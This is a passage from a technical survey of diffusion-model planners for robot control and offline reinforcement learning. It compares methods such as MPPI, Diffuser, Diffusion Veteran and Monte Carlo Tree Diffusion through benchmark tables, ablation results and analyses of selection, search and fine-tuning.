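| Source of dynamics | Simulator or separate model | Recorded trajectories, stored in the network |
| Behaviour prior | None learned from recordings | Learned trajectory prior |
| After a change in the environment | Update the simulator | Collect new data and retrain |
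| Computation for one plan | Many simulated rollouts | Repeated passes through the network and guide |

Because MPPI has no behaviour prior, it can find useful motions that nobody recorded, but it can also produce aggressive or unstable ones. Pan and colleagues added partial human motion data to make a humanoid's jogging steadier and more natural. Some versions of MPPI include a Gaussian prior over the controls, as Li and Chen explain, but when its mean is zero, it only favours small actions and contains no information about which routes or gaits have worked before.

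One MPPI update with 1,000 samples of 50 steps requires 50,000 simulator steps, though a graphics processor can run the samples in parallel. Whether this update is faster than Diffuser's 20 guided network passes depends on the simulator, the network and the hardware.

### Diffuser's comparisons with MPPI

Janner and colleagues gave MPPI the true dynamics of the D4RL mazes, so it made no prediction errors. MPPI still scored far below Diffuser, which averaged 119.5 with one goal and 129.4 with changing goals.

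| Maze | MPPI, one goal | MPPI, changing goals |
|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 33.2 | 41.2 |
| Medium | 10.2 | 15.4 |
| Large | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| Average | 16.2 | 21.5 |

If no sampled sequence reaches the goal, all have the same cost and weight, so the MPPI update is just the average of random noise. Longer routes make this more likely, which fits the falling scores in larger mazes. The experiment shows how much Diffuser's goal input and its prior learned from maze trips can help when rewards are sparse, but it is not a general ranking of the two methods. A cost based on the remaining path length would have let MPPI favor sequences that got closer to the goal. Janner and colleagues also do not list MPPI's horizon, noise level or number of samples.

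Diffuser did no better than random when it was used only as a dynamics model inside conventional optimizers, including MPPI. Janner and colleagues attributed this to separating modeling from planning, but another possible explanation is that MPPI queries the network with randomly perturbed action sequences, which are unlike any in its training data.

### Diffusion models inside predictive control

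The later paper *Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (Zhou, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) shows that separate diffusion models can work well in a conventional planning loop. One model proposes action sequences and the other predicts the resulting states. At each time step, the planner, D-MPC, samples action sequences, predicts their outcomes, scores them with a learned estimate of return and executes the first action of the best one. This is random shooting with proposals that resemble recorded behaviour, so the dynamics model mostly makes predictions for inputs close to its training data.

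On six locomotion datasets, an earlier offline planner with one-step networks and MPPI-style optimization averaged 33.1. Using a diffusion model for the proposals and simple ranking instead of the optimizer raised the average to 52.9. Proposing several actions at once raised it to 57.1, and predicting all the future states together raised it to 66.0. Zhou and colleagues list Diffuser at 63.8 on the same datasets, but the scores that Janner and colleagues published average 66.4, so this last version and Diffuser are best regarded as equal here.

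Separating the models makes a clearer difference when the robot changes. Zhou and colleagues limited the torque at one of Walker2d's foot joints, then collected 100 episodes on the damaged robot. They fine-tuned only D-MPC's dynamics model, but had to fine-tune all of Diffuser.

| Walker2d score | D-MPC | Diffuser |
|---|---|---|
| Before the damage | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| After the damage | 22.7 | 25.9 |
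| After fine-tuning | 30.7 | 6.8 |

Diffuser probably got worse because the new recordings also changed its behaviour prior, training it to imitate a robot that was walking badly. D-MPC avoided this but regained only about 15 percent of the lost score. When the reward changed instead of the robot, for example to make the robot jump or keep its head low, Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between the planners.

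The alternating updates in *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* let a learned dynamics model correct a plan before it is complete. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) adjusts the parameters of a pretrained policy by taking gradient steps through the predicted rollout, instead of ranking samples.

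Huang, Balim and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, brought a joint model of states and actions, like Diffuser's, to a real four-legged robot. At every denoising step, their planner adds a reward gradient and projects the plan onto the allowed joint positions and speeds. It denoises several candidates in parallel and executes the one with the highest predicted reward. In simulation, they measured how far the robot fell short of each new objective, with lower penalties being better:

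| Objective | One plan, no gradient | Best of 100, no gradient | One plan, with gradient | Best of 100, with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low joint speed | 0.973 | 0.743 | 0.762 | 0.684 |
| Low energy use | 0.825 | 0.626 | 0.519 | 0.482 |
| Balance | 0.768 | 0.650 | 0.562 | 0.551 |

On four of six objectives, including energy and balance, a single guided plan did better than the best of 100 unguided ones. Ranking unguided plans can only select from what the model already generates, while the gradient used in guidance can also change the plans. On the real robot, the energy objective reduced battery use by 20 percent. The robot also lowered its body from 25 to 18 cm while walking. The recordings contained both heights but no transition between them.

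With training on recorded data alone, the planner did not walk reliably: the real robot completed 20 percent of its 10-metre trials at 0.5 m/s and none at 1 m/s. After further training in varied simulated conditions, it completed all trials at both speeds. Huang and colleagues did not compare their planner with MPPI or DIAL-MPC, so it is unknown whether the learned prior is better than a good simulator for this task.

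### Starting from the previous plan

Consecutive plans usually differ little, because the robot has moved only one step. MPPI exploits this by shifting its last action sequence forward and sampling new perturbations around it. This is a warm start. Diffuser's version adds noise to the previous plan up to an intermediate level k and denoises from there:

τᵏ = cₖτ_prev + σₖε

A lower k saves more denoising steps but makes it harder for the plan to change. Suppose two routes, at +1 and −1, are equally good, and the previous plan used +1. With an exact sampler, a full restart switches to −1 half the time. Adding noise to the previous plan only until cₖ = 0.8 reduces this to 13 percent, and stopping at cₖ = 0.95 reduces it to 0.2 percent. A warm start with little noise keeps the controller from switching back and forth between routes, but makes it slow to abandon a route that has become bad.

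Huang and colleagues encountered this problem on their robot. Planning from scratch with ten denoising steps had a latency of 198 milliseconds. Reusing the previous plan in place of up to seven of the steps cut this to 77 milliseconds. Letting the robot carry out the last three actions of the old plan while the computer prepared the new one cut it to 22 milliseconds and allowed control at 50 Hz. The robot could walk forward and turn, but it failed when told to walk backward. Resetting the stored plan fixed this, with a latency of 21 milliseconds.

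## What ablation studies show about performance

Published diffusion planners usually differ in several parts at once, so comparing their scores does not show which part made one better. An ablation study changes one part of a system, keeps the rest and measures the effect. In the largest such study of trajectory diffusion, *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu and colleagues trained and evaluated more than 6,000 models. They looked for the best overall configuration using grid search and manual tuning, then replaced one component at a time. Most of the comparisons use D4RL's kitchen tasks, AntMaze and the two-dimensional mazes (Maze2D).

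### Diffusion Veteran

The search produced a planner that Lu and colleagues named Diffusion Veteran. It generates 50 plans that contain only states, keeping the current state fixed and using no guidance during denoising. A critic estimates each plan's return, and the planner selects the plan with the highest estimate. An inverse dynamics model then computes the action for that plan's first transition.

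| Average score | Diffuser | Diffusion Veteran | Diffusion-QL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 54.1 | 83.8 | 60.3 |
| AntMaze | 13.3 | 83.2 | 80.5 |
| Maze2D | 119.5 | 163.6 | 159.8 |
| Locomotion | 77.5 | 83.5 | 89.1 |

Diffusion-QL is a diffusion policy that generates only the next action. Its training combines imitation of the data with reinforcement learning from a critic. Lu and colleagues measured Diffusion Veteran's scores, but took Diffuser's scores from the literature and Diffusion-QL's from *CleanDiffuser* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a code library that re-implements nine diffusion algorithms. Diffusion-QL scored highest on the locomotion tasks. Lu and colleagues suggest that running forward needs little foresight, whereas the other tasks have sparse rewards and require the controller to reach precise goals.

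### State plans, skipped steps and network type

Lu and colleagues found that planning only the states and inferring the actions afterwards worked much better for the robots in Kitchen and AntMaze than generating both together, as Diffuser does. When the plan covered every time step, state plans averaged 77.5 in Kitchen, against 52.3 for joint plans, and 57.8 in AntMaze, against 44.2. In Maze2D, where the controller only moves a ball, joint plans did slightly better, with 151.1 against 142.4. A likely reason is that robot actions have more dimensions, which makes the joint distribution harder to learn.

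A plan can also skip time steps, keeping only every fifteenth state, for example. A longer interval, or planning stride, lets the same number of planned states reach further ahead. In AntMaze, Diffusion Veteran plans 40 states that are 25 steps apart, so each plan spans 975 steps. Compared with planning every step, the best stride raised the average score from 77.5 to 83.8 in Kitchen, from 57.8 to 83.2 in AntMaze and from 142.4 to 163.6 in Maze2D. Lu and colleagues conclude that skipping steps helps in almost all cases, but the choice of stride matters, and a stride of 5 scored only 29.6 in AntMaze.

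As the denoising network, a Transformer, in which every planned state can draw directly on every other, did better than Diffuser's convolutional U-Net on eight of nine sub-tasks. In Kitchen, the Transformer's first layer gave high attention weights to states about 25 time steps away, whether the planned states were one or four time steps apart. This suggests that distant parts of the plan matter there, although attention weights do not prove what causes good performance. A single-layer Transformer was adequate only in the simplest maze, but adding more layers did not always help.

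The size of the Transformer's advantage is uncertain. In Kitchen, the U-Net version of Diffusion Veteran never scored above 32.0, whereas Diffuser, which also uses a U-Net, scored 54.1, so the rest of Diffusion Veteran's configuration may have suited the Transformer better. Lu and colleagues also checked their findings on Adroit, a simulated robot hand with four tasks and two datasets for each. A U-Net with 4 million parameters scored about zero there, but one with 63 million scored 67.8, close to the 69.5 of a Transformer with only 2.6 million.

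### Selection and guidance compared

Lu and colleagues also changed the way the planner steers. The table gives each method's average at its own best stride. (Adroit results are for a stride of 2 only.)

| Steering | Kitchen | AntMaze | Maze2D | Adroit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 68.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Classifier guidance | 62.3 | 71.3 | 127.3 | 62.0 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 88.6 | 57.1 | 93.5 | 67.7 |
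| Best of 50 plans | 83.8 | 83.2 | 163.6 | 69.5 |

Best-of-N selection performed best except in Kitchen, where classifier-free guidance was slightly better. Lu and colleagues tuned the guidance strength for each task, and also the target return for classifier-free guidance, so poor tuning of the alternatives does not explain this result. They suspect that classifier-free guidance does worse elsewhere partly because its target return is fixed, while the return still available changes as the task proceeds.

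The main hypothesis is that choosing the best of many unguided plans can beat guidance when the data contain many near-optimal trajectories. If one in twenty unguided plans is excellent, a batch of 50 has about a 92 percent chance of containing at least one. If excellent plans are much rarer, guidance may make them more common.

To support this hypothesis, Lu and colleagues plotted histograms of the return that followed each recorded state. Maze2D and AntMaze had many values near the top of the range, while most Kitchen values were well below it. However, the AntMaze histogram leaves out failed trajectories, so it cannot show what share of all the recordings was near-optimal. A state's value also depends on its position, so a state next to the goal can have a high value even if the controller is clumsy. The histograms are compatible with the hypothesis but do not establish it, especially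 as they cover only three domains and the explanation came after the results.

Adroit allows a small further test because half of its datasets come from an expert and the other half mix human demonstrations with an imitation policy's attempts. Selection averages 115.4 on the expert data, compared with 111.7 for classifier-free guidance, and 23.6 on the mixed data, compared with 23.8. The direction of these differences fits the hypothesis, but selection's entire lead on the expert data comes from one task, hammering a nail. A better test would vary the share of expert data within a single task.

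### Limits of the comparisons

Changing one component at a time shows how much that component matters to Diffusion Veteran, not how much it matters to planners generally. For example, in Kitchen, moving from a stride of 1 to 4 raised the score by 6 points with selection, but without steering the score fell from 64.5 to 52.0. In AntMaze, the Transformer outscored the U-Net at the stride that Diffusion Veteran uses, but at a stride of 15 the U-Net scored 81.1 and the Transformer 79.4.

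Lu and colleagues also chose the configuration by its scores on the same benchmark tasks they reported, which tends to make the winner look better than it is. A real offline problem might not allow thousands of trial runs in a simulator. The Adroit check reduces this concern. There the planner averaged 69.5 without tuning for individual tasks, close to the 71.2 that Decision Diffuser averaged after a search over 35 settings per task.

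Re-implementations change scores by as much as some components do, so small differences between systems from different papers mean little. Ki, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt Diffusion Veteran and obtained 74.8 in Kitchen, 79.9 in AntMaze and 158.5 in Maze2D. The 9-point drop in Kitchen is larger than the 4.8-point difference between classifier-free guidance and selection. In AntMaze, Dong and colleagues' version of Diffusion-QL scored 80.5, compared with 64.6 in the original paper. Their version of IDQL, another diffusion policy, scored 59.8 instead of 75.2.

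Dong and colleagues also observe that diffusion planners generally sample several candidates and execute the best one, so part of a guided planner's score may come from this selection. The "unguided" sampling in Diffusion Veteran uses no guidance during denoising, but choosing the plan with the highest predicted return is still a form of optimization. In the large maze, Ki and colleagues found that a single sample often missed the high-value plans, while choosing among 500 or 5,000 samples tended to select plans that were unlike the training data and had inflated value estimates.

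The paper's own method, Prior Guidance, learns which starting noise leads to high-value plans. A penalty keeps the learned noise distribution close to the usual Gaussian, and the planner needs only one sample. Prior Guidance scored 81.3 in Kitchen, 83.4 in AntMaze and 164.6 in Maze2D, better in all three than the paper's version of Diffusion Veteran, which selects a plan from 50 samples. Selection is therefore a strong way to steer the planner, but not the best one.

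### Choosing the action for a planned transition

Even a good plan leaves open which action to take when several lead to the same next state. An inverse dynamics model learned from recordings answers according to past behaviour. For a current state s and planned next state g, it samples actions from

p_I(a | s, g) ∝ P(g | s, a) p_B(a | s)

where P is the probability that the action leads to g, and p_B is how often the recorded controllers took that action in s. *DPDP* replaces p_B with p_Q, a diffusion policy that a critic has trained to prefer valuable actions:

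p*(a | s, g) ∝ P(g | s, a) p_Q(a | s) ∝ p_I(a | s, g) p_Q(a | s) / p_B(a | s)

Suppose actions A and B reach the planned state g equally reliably. If the recorded controllers took A 90 percent of the time, the ordinary model also chooses A 90 percent of the time. The new model instead matches the trained policy, so if the policy takes B 90 percent of the time, the new model does too. An action that cannot reach g still has zero probability.

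One version of the method leaves the trained networks unchanged and combines their noise predictions as ε_I + ε_Q − ε_B. As with sums of guides, this is exact only for clean actions, so the sampler adds a Langevin step at each noise level. One step raised the AntMaze average from 79.2 to 82.4, but three lowered it to 73.0. Another version trains a single network to imitate the combined distribution.

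| Average score | Planner | Policy | Combined while sampling | Combined by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 83.4 | 88.8 | 84.5 | 84.3 |
| AntMaze | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.4 | 85.7 |
| Maze2D | 159.5 | 158.2 | 168.9 | 167.4 |

*DPDP* compares a planner that is a version of Diffusion Veteran with a policy that is a version of Diffusion-QL, using the same noise schedule for actions in both. They perform almost equally well on the mazes, which weakens the earlier finding that planning is better there. Kitchen, where Diffusion Veteran led by a wide margin, gives stronger evidence for planning, but *DPDP* does not include it.

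The combined methods improved the planner's average on all three task sets. The evidence is clearest in Maze2D, where both versions gained about 8 or 9 points. In AntMaze, nearly three quarters of the trained version's gain came from one of four datasets. The locomotion average rose by only about a point, so the policy kept its lead. In locomotion tasks, the planned next state already largely determines the action, so the critic has few distinct actions to choose from. A simpler method, which draws 16 actions from the inverse dynamics model and executes the one the critic rates highest, raised the Maze2D average to 163.0, less than either combined method.

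### How much performance comes from guidance

A rough estimate from the scores without steering is that selection provided 8.6 of Diffusion Veteran's 69.5 points on Adroit, 14.9 of 83.2 in AntMaze, 19.3 of 83.8 in Kitchen and 104.8 of 163.6 in Maze2D. Its share of the final score ranges from about an eighth to nearly two thirds. The large share in Maze2D makes sense because the recordings show trips between random locations and the planner fixes only the start of each plan. Without a critic to pick plans that lead to the goal, many would go elsewhere. Diffuser gets the goal's location through inpainting instead.

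Classifier guidance, the kind that Diffuser uses for rewards, contributed much less. Compared with no steering, it added 68.5 points in Maze2D but only 3.0 in AntMaze and 1.1 on Adroit, and it lowered the Kitchen score by 2.2. The difference may arise because inexact gradients push plans away from the data, but the study did not test this.

Results for diffusion policies are also modest. *ReGuide* (2026) reports that guidance raised success on the Transport robot task from 46.6 to 51.0 percent, using a rule that switched guidance off when the policy was too far from its targets. *Modular Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) found that policies trained without guidance improved faster at first, because guidance from a barely trained critic is poor, but their rewards varied more.

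In AntMaze, Diffusion Veteran scored 68.3 without guidance or selection, five times Diffuser's score with guidance, so most of the improvement came from other changes. Diffusion Veteran used a longer stride, a Transformer, a separate inverse dynamics model and different data preparation, and the effects of these changes interact too much to assign each a fixed share of the improvement. For tasks like these, having a model that generates good plans without guidance or selection matters more than the choice of guidance method.

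## Adding search and spending more compute at inference

A trained planner can often improve its plans by computing for longer before it acts. It can denoise in smaller steps, sample more plans and choose among them, or search through partial plans.

### Steps, samples and search

More denoising steps make the sampler follow the path from noise to plan more accurately, but they help little once its numerical error is small. Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025) note in *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* that the gains level off quickly. Drawing more plans gives the planner alternatives, but it evaluates each plan only when it is complete, and failed plans don't influence later draws.

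The name "search" best fits a procedure that evaluates partial plans, uses the results to decide which ones to extend, and can return to an earlier choice if a branch turns out badly. Checking partial plans can greatly reduce the number of segments generated. Suppose a plan has five segments, each with a one in five chance of being good. On average, only one complete plan in 3,125 is then good, so independent sampling generates about 15,600 segments per success. A planner that can check each segment before generating the next needs about 25. This saving requires reliable checks on unfinished plans. Going back matters when a segment looks good but leads to a dead end, as often happens in a maze. The particle methods that correct inexact guidance meet only part of the definition, because they never return to a particle they have dropped.

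### Best-of-N as a second dial

Best-of-N selection is not search in this sense, but N does control how strongly the planner optimizes. Let F(τ) be the probability that a plan drawn from the prior scores below τ. If no two plans tie, τ wins when the other N − 1 plans all score lower, so the executed plan has the density

q_N(τ) = N p(τ) F(τ)ᴺ⁻¹

The KL divergence from the prior is the average of log N + (N − 1) log F over winning plans. For the winner, F is the largest of N uniform random numbers, and its logarithm averages −1/N. Therefore

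KL(q_N‖p) = log N − (N − 1)/N

If plans can tie, this is an upper bound, because a random tie-breaker would restore the equality and ignoring the tie-breaker afterwards cannot increase the divergence.

For the Gaussian prior with J = x, selection comes close to the highest return possible at its KL, which exact tilting achieves:

| N | KL | Expected return, best of N | Expected return, exact tilting at the same KL |
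|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

Each doubling of the number of samples N adds less than 0.7 to the KL divergence from the prior. Exact tilting at β = 6 has a KL of 18, and selection would need about 180 million samples to match it. The compute needed for sampling therefore limits how far selection can move from the prior.

This limit helps when the critic is wrong. Since q_N is never more than N times p, the planner executes a plan from a set B of bad plans with probability at most N p(B), however much the critic overrates them. If p(B) is one in ten thousand, the bound is 0.1 percent for N = 10 and 10 percent for N = 1,000. With exact tilting, the bound grows exponentially with the size of the overestimate.

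In the earlier example, the critic misses the harm of an extreme y. Exact tilting achieves its highest true return at β = 4 and loses all its gains by β = 8. Best-of-N selection raises the true return from −0.5 to 0.7 with 10 samples and to 1.4 with 1,000. The return starts to fall only beyond 100,000 samples. Losing all the gains would take more than 10¹⁸ samples, whereas a designer using gradient guidance can lose them by changing one number.

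Selection is more vulnerable than guidance to isolated errors in the critic's scores. If one plan in a thousand has a wildly inflated score, a planner that picks the best of 1,000 will execute such a plan 63 percent of the time, whereas following the gradient may never lead to such a narrow spike. However, only guidance can push plans away from the data, which may partly explain why choosing the best of 50 plans did better in most of the ablation comparisons.

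### Partial plans with Diffusion Forcing

Diffuser is poorly suited to searching through partial plans because all its time steps share one noise level. Halfway through denoising, it has a blurred version of the whole route, and no part of the route is settled. *Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Martí Monsó and colleagues, 2024) gives each time step its own noise level. In training, the level kₜ for time step t is drawn independently of the others:

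noisy xₜ = c(kₜ) xₜ + σ(kₜ) εₜ

The network receives the noisy trajectory and the noise level of each step, and it predicts the noise in every step. A step at level 0 is exact, and a step at the highest level carries almost no information.

After this training, the sampler can finish the first 100 steps of a plan while the other 400 are still noise. Because the network has learned from clean steps next to noisy ones, it can continue from this partial plan without the error that Diffuser introduces by overwriting entries. The sampler can also stagger the noise levels, partly denoising later steps while it finishes earlier ones.

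### Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion

Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion (MCTD), by Yoon and colleagues, combines a trajectory diffusion model with an adapted form of Monte Carlo tree search, which is used in game-playing programs such as AlphaGo.

MCTD divides a plan of, for example, 500 time steps into five subplans. Each node of the tree holds one subplan, and the path from the root to a node is a partial plan. MCTD branches on the guidance scale because branching on actions, as tree search normally does, would give infinitely many branches for a robot with continuous actions. In the medium and large point mazes, the scale options are 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, and the guide penalizes the distance from each planned state to the goal. At scale 0, the next subplan imitates the recordings, so it may move away from the goal and around an obstacle. Higher scales make it head for the goal more directly.

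Each round starts at the root and moves down the tree. At each fully expanded node, MCTD chooses the child with the highest upper confidence bound, which in its standard form is

average score + c √(ln n_parent / n_child)

where n counts visits and c sets how much the search favours neglected branches. With c = 1, a child that has averaged 0.6 over ten visits gets 1.10, and one that has averaged 0.5 over two visits gets 1.61. The search therefore goes to the second child, about which it knows less.

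When MCTD reaches a node with an untried guidance scale, it expands the tree by denoising a new subplan at that scale, conditioned on the earlier subplans. It then completes the plan quickly and roughly, moving ten noise levels at a time.

A hand-written formula scores the completed plan. It penalizes physically impossible jumps in position and gives a reward of (H − t)/H for reaching the goal at step t of H, so arriving at step 200 of 500 earns 0.6. MCTD then adds the score to the total of every node on the path back to the root. A good plan raises the average of each choice that led to it, so later rounds visit those choices more often. The search ends when it finds a successful plan or after 500 rounds.

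The success rates, in percent, were:

| Planner | Point, medium | Point, large | Point, giant | Ant, medium | Ant, large | Ant, giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, one plan | 58 | 44 | 0 | 36 | 14 | 0 |
| Diffuser, best of many plans | 60 | 34 | 4 | 48 | 20 | 4 |
| Diffuser with goal inpainting | 84 | 94 | 30 | 100 | 86 | 12 |
| Diffusion Forcing | 65 | 74 | 50 | 90 | 57 | 24 |
| MCTD | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 94 |

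Choosing among many Diffuser plans took about as many denoising steps as MCTD and used the same scoring formula, yet it hardly improved on a single plan. Search does not explain all of MCTD's advantage, because the two methods also use different generators. The methods in the first two rows are weak baselines because they steer by distance to the goal, and Diffuser's own inpainting did much better. For the ant, Yoon and colleagues counted the best of three trials for every method, which inflates all their scores.

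In the ablations, a greedy version, which picks the best subplan at each branching point and never goes back, solved the medium, large and giant point mazes 62, 40 and 0 percent of the time. Giving it 20 options per branching point instead of 5 did not help. In the giant maze, tree search without staggered noise levels succeeded 18 percent of the time and staggered levels without a tree succeeded 34 percent of the time, so the full method's success depended on both.

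MCTD is also less sensitive to the choice of guidance scale. It solved all three point mazes every time even when the options included 10 and 100, presumably because it used the scores to avoid the bad settings. It did worse when no option was suitable, with success in the giant maze falling to 74 percent when all scales were between 4 and 8, and to 54 percent when none was above 0.1.

The search is slow. In the large point maze, planning with five subplans took 65 seconds. Treating the plan as a single piece took 11 seconds but lowered success to 80 percent. With 20 subplans, the search used all 500 rounds, took 131 seconds, and succeeded 92 percent of the time. Independent samples can run in parallel, but each round of MCTD depends on the rounds before it. A successor, *Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion* (2025), claims a 100-fold speedup from parallel planning over sparser trajectories.

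Tree search did not make up for training trajectories that were much shorter than the required trip. In that setting, MCTD with replanning solved the large point maze 20 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for Diffuser with replanning. Execution can also limit success. In a task with two cubes, MCTD with replanning succeeded 50 percent of the time, but 78 percent when it used a low-level controller trained only on single cubes.

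### Branching over noise levels and composed segments

The levels of a search tree can also correspond to noise levels. In *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) adapt two textbook algorithms to denoising. Breadth-first search denoises several samples together and gives more descendants to the promising ones. Depth-first search denoises one sample at a time, and if the sample's estimated score falls too low, the search adds noise to return to an earlier level and tries again. Both have to score plans that are still noisy, and at high noise levels the predicted clean plan may be an average of several different routes. MCTD reduces this problem by fully denoising the beginning of a plan before scoring the whole plan.

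CDGS is a guided search over composed segments that keeps a population of long plans and repeatedly resamples, ranks and prunes them during denoising. In tests by Lee and colleagues, who developed a rival method, CDGS did better than CompDiffuser in the giant ant maze, but planning took 57 seconds instead of 9. In the large ant maze, it lowered success from 89 to 63 percent with the same segment model. Lee and colleagues' own guidance did better than CDGS in both mazes and took about 5 seconds per plan in the giant one.

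### Trees with a true simulator

If a planner has an accurate simulator, it can check each branch instead of relying on a learned estimate. *Train-Once Plan-Anywhere Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Diffusion Trees* (Hassidof, Jurgenson and Solovey, 2025) combines a diffusion policy with a rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), a classical motion planner. The combined system, DiTree, picks a random state and finds the nearest node in the tree. From that node, the policy uses a local obstacle map to propose a sequence of actions toward the goal or the random state. DiTree runs the actions through the robot's dynamics model and adds the resulting path to the tree only if it is collision-free. Any node can grow a new branch later, so a dead end does not stop the search.

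Hassidof and colleagues prove that the chance of failure after k samples is at most ae⁻ᵇᵏ, where a and b are positive constants. The theorem requires smooth enough dynamics, a problem whose solution has some margin for error, and a policy that gives every action sequence a positive probability density. Because of that last property, a diffusion prior guards only weakly against bad plans, but the search can eventually find a good one. Since b may be small, the theorem does not guarantee success within a practical time limit.

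DiTree's policy was trained in one maze and tested in 15 scenarios on unfamiliar maps, with 20 trials each and a limit of 120 seconds. DiTree's success rate was on average 30 percent higher than with the policy alone or the classical planners. The classical planners failed completely for the ant robot. Since one query can require hundreds of proposals, DiTree generates each in a single step of a flow model, giving up some quality for speed.

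### Searching over the noise input

A deterministic diffusion sampler always turns the same starting noise into the same output. A planner can therefore choose the noise and let the sampler turn it into a plausible plan. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, use this idea in ID-WM. Its diffusion model takes the current state s and a noise vector z, and generates a subgoal that the robot should be able to reach within a fixed number of steps:

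subgoal = G(s, z)

The planner chains five subgoals and uses the cross-entropy method to find the noise vectors that bring the last subgoal closest to the goal. A second model then finds the actions between subgoals, again with the cross-entropy method. Extreme noise vectors can produce impossible subgoals, so the planner adds a penalty for entries with an absolute value above 2. This penalty consistently improved success, as did drawing more samples.

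ID-WM optimizes complete chains of subgoals and does not return to abandoned ones, so it lies between best-of-N selection and tree search. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) makes the connection to best-of-N selection explicit for a similar planner. The planner's first round is best-of-N selection, because it draws noise from the standard Gaussian and ranks the results. Later rounds concentrate on the noise that produced the best results.

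On PushT, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a random target, ID-WM succeeded 77 percent of the time and took 53 seconds per goal. A planner that used only one model, of the same kind as ID-WM's lower level, succeeded 21 percent of the time in 17 seconds. When it replanned 45 times instead of 15, it took as long as ID-WM but still succeeded only 28 percent of the time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that its main problem was accumulated prediction error rather than too little search. Diffuser replanned after every action, which took 24 minutes per goal, and failed every trial. When ID-WM planned from images, it reached random targets only 26 percent of the time.

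### When extra compute helps

The benefit of a larger search depends on how well the planner's scores track true returns. If both are Gaussian with correlation ρ, the best-scoring of N plans has a true return that averages ρm_N standard deviations above the mean, where m_N is the expected maximum of N standard Gaussian samples. At ρ = 0.5, 10 samples gain 0.77 standard deviations and 1,000 gain 1.62. At ρ = 0.9, 10 samples gain 1.38, which would take more than 200 samples at ρ = 0.5. If ρ is negative, drawing more samples lowers the average true return of the chosen plan.

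*Search or Scoring?* (2026) found the same pattern in planners that use a separate visual dynamics model. On the simulated robot tasks where the model ranked candidate action sequences most accurately, considering more candidates raised the success rate from 47 to 63 percent. On the tasks where it ranked them least accurately, the success rate fell from 42 to 32 percent.

Better candidates can also make the executed plan worse. Pei, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ExecDiffuser*, studied a driving planner that generates several trajectories and executes one. They restarted the simulator from the same situation for each candidate and drove it for eight seconds, which showed how good the best available plan was. They then improved the generator but kept the same imitation-trained selector:

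| | Original generator | Better generator |
|---|---|---|
| Best available plan | 90.33 | 91.36 |
| Executed plan | 89.82 | 89.64 |
| Loss from selection | 0.51 | 1.72 |

The drop in the executed score is small, but it appeared in all five training runs, and its 95 percent interval (0.03 to 0.34 points) excludes zero. The stronger generator produced better plans, but the selector more often failed to pick them.

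Pei and colleagues then trained a new selector on evidence about safety, route and progress, together with the previously chosen plan. With their final generator fixed, the planner chose the best available plan in 86.6 percent of cases, up from 56.4 percent, and the loss from selection fell from 2.50 to 0.62. In simulations with reactive traffic, generating two, four or eight candidates depending on the scene scored 87.11, compared with 86.52 for always generating eight, and cut planning time from 80 to 59.5 milliseconds.

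Drawing more samples is worthwhile when good plans are reasonably common in the prior and the critic can recognize them. Tree search is more useful when good complete plans are rare but good segments are common, and when the planner can check unfinished plans reliably, preferably with a simulator. If the critic ranks plans badly, improving it is a better use of compute, because a larger search will mostly find plans that the critic overrates.

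## Training the objective into the weights

Guidance, selection and search all add computation each time the controller plans. Fine-tuning does this computation in advance, by changing the diffusion model's weights until ordinary sampling produces plans with high returns. It is hard to work out how a change in the weights affects the return, because the return is known only after many random denoising steps.

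### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) presents DDPO, a method that fine-tunes image generators by treating each denoising step as an action in a reinforcement learning problem. At noise level i, the state is the noisy image xⁱ with its prompt c, and the action is the slightly cleaner image xⁱ⁻¹. The reward is r(x⁰, c) for the final step, which produces the clean image x⁰, and zero for every earlier step.

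The probability of a finished image has no usable formula, because many denoising paths could have led to it. A single step is much simpler. It draws from a Gaussian around the network's predicted mean, so its log probability is easy to compute and differentiate. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the weights θ, called the policy gradient, is then

∇E[r] = E[r(x⁰, c) ∑ᵢ ∇log p_θ(xⁱ⁻¹ | xⁱ, c)]

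In practice, Black and colleagues subtract the prompt's average reward from each image's reward. The update then moves the predicted mean at every noise level toward the point the sampler drew if the image scored above average, and away from it if the image scored below. The update uses only the reward's value, so the reward need not be differentiable, unlike the guide in gradient guidance. Black and colleagues could therefore reward images for compressing to a small file size.

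This gradient is valid only for images generated with the current weights. A second version of DDPO takes several updates per batch by multiplying each denoising step's term by the ratio of the step's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. It stops rewarding further changes once the ratio is too far from 1. This version worked slightly better than the first. Fine-tuning for aesthetic quality on prompts for 45 common animals also raised the scores of images of other animals and, to a lesser degree, of everyday objects.

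*VGGRPO* (2026) applies the same decision process to video generators, with a reward for geometric consistency. Such training might reduce the impossible events in video planners' output, but a geometrically consistent video can still show the robot failing its task.

### Two nested time scales

A robot policy also has to act repeatedly in an environment. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (Ren, Lidard and colleagues, 2024) places the denoising process inside the control process. Its method, DPPO, fine-tunes policies that generate short action sequences instead of whole trajectories of states and actions.

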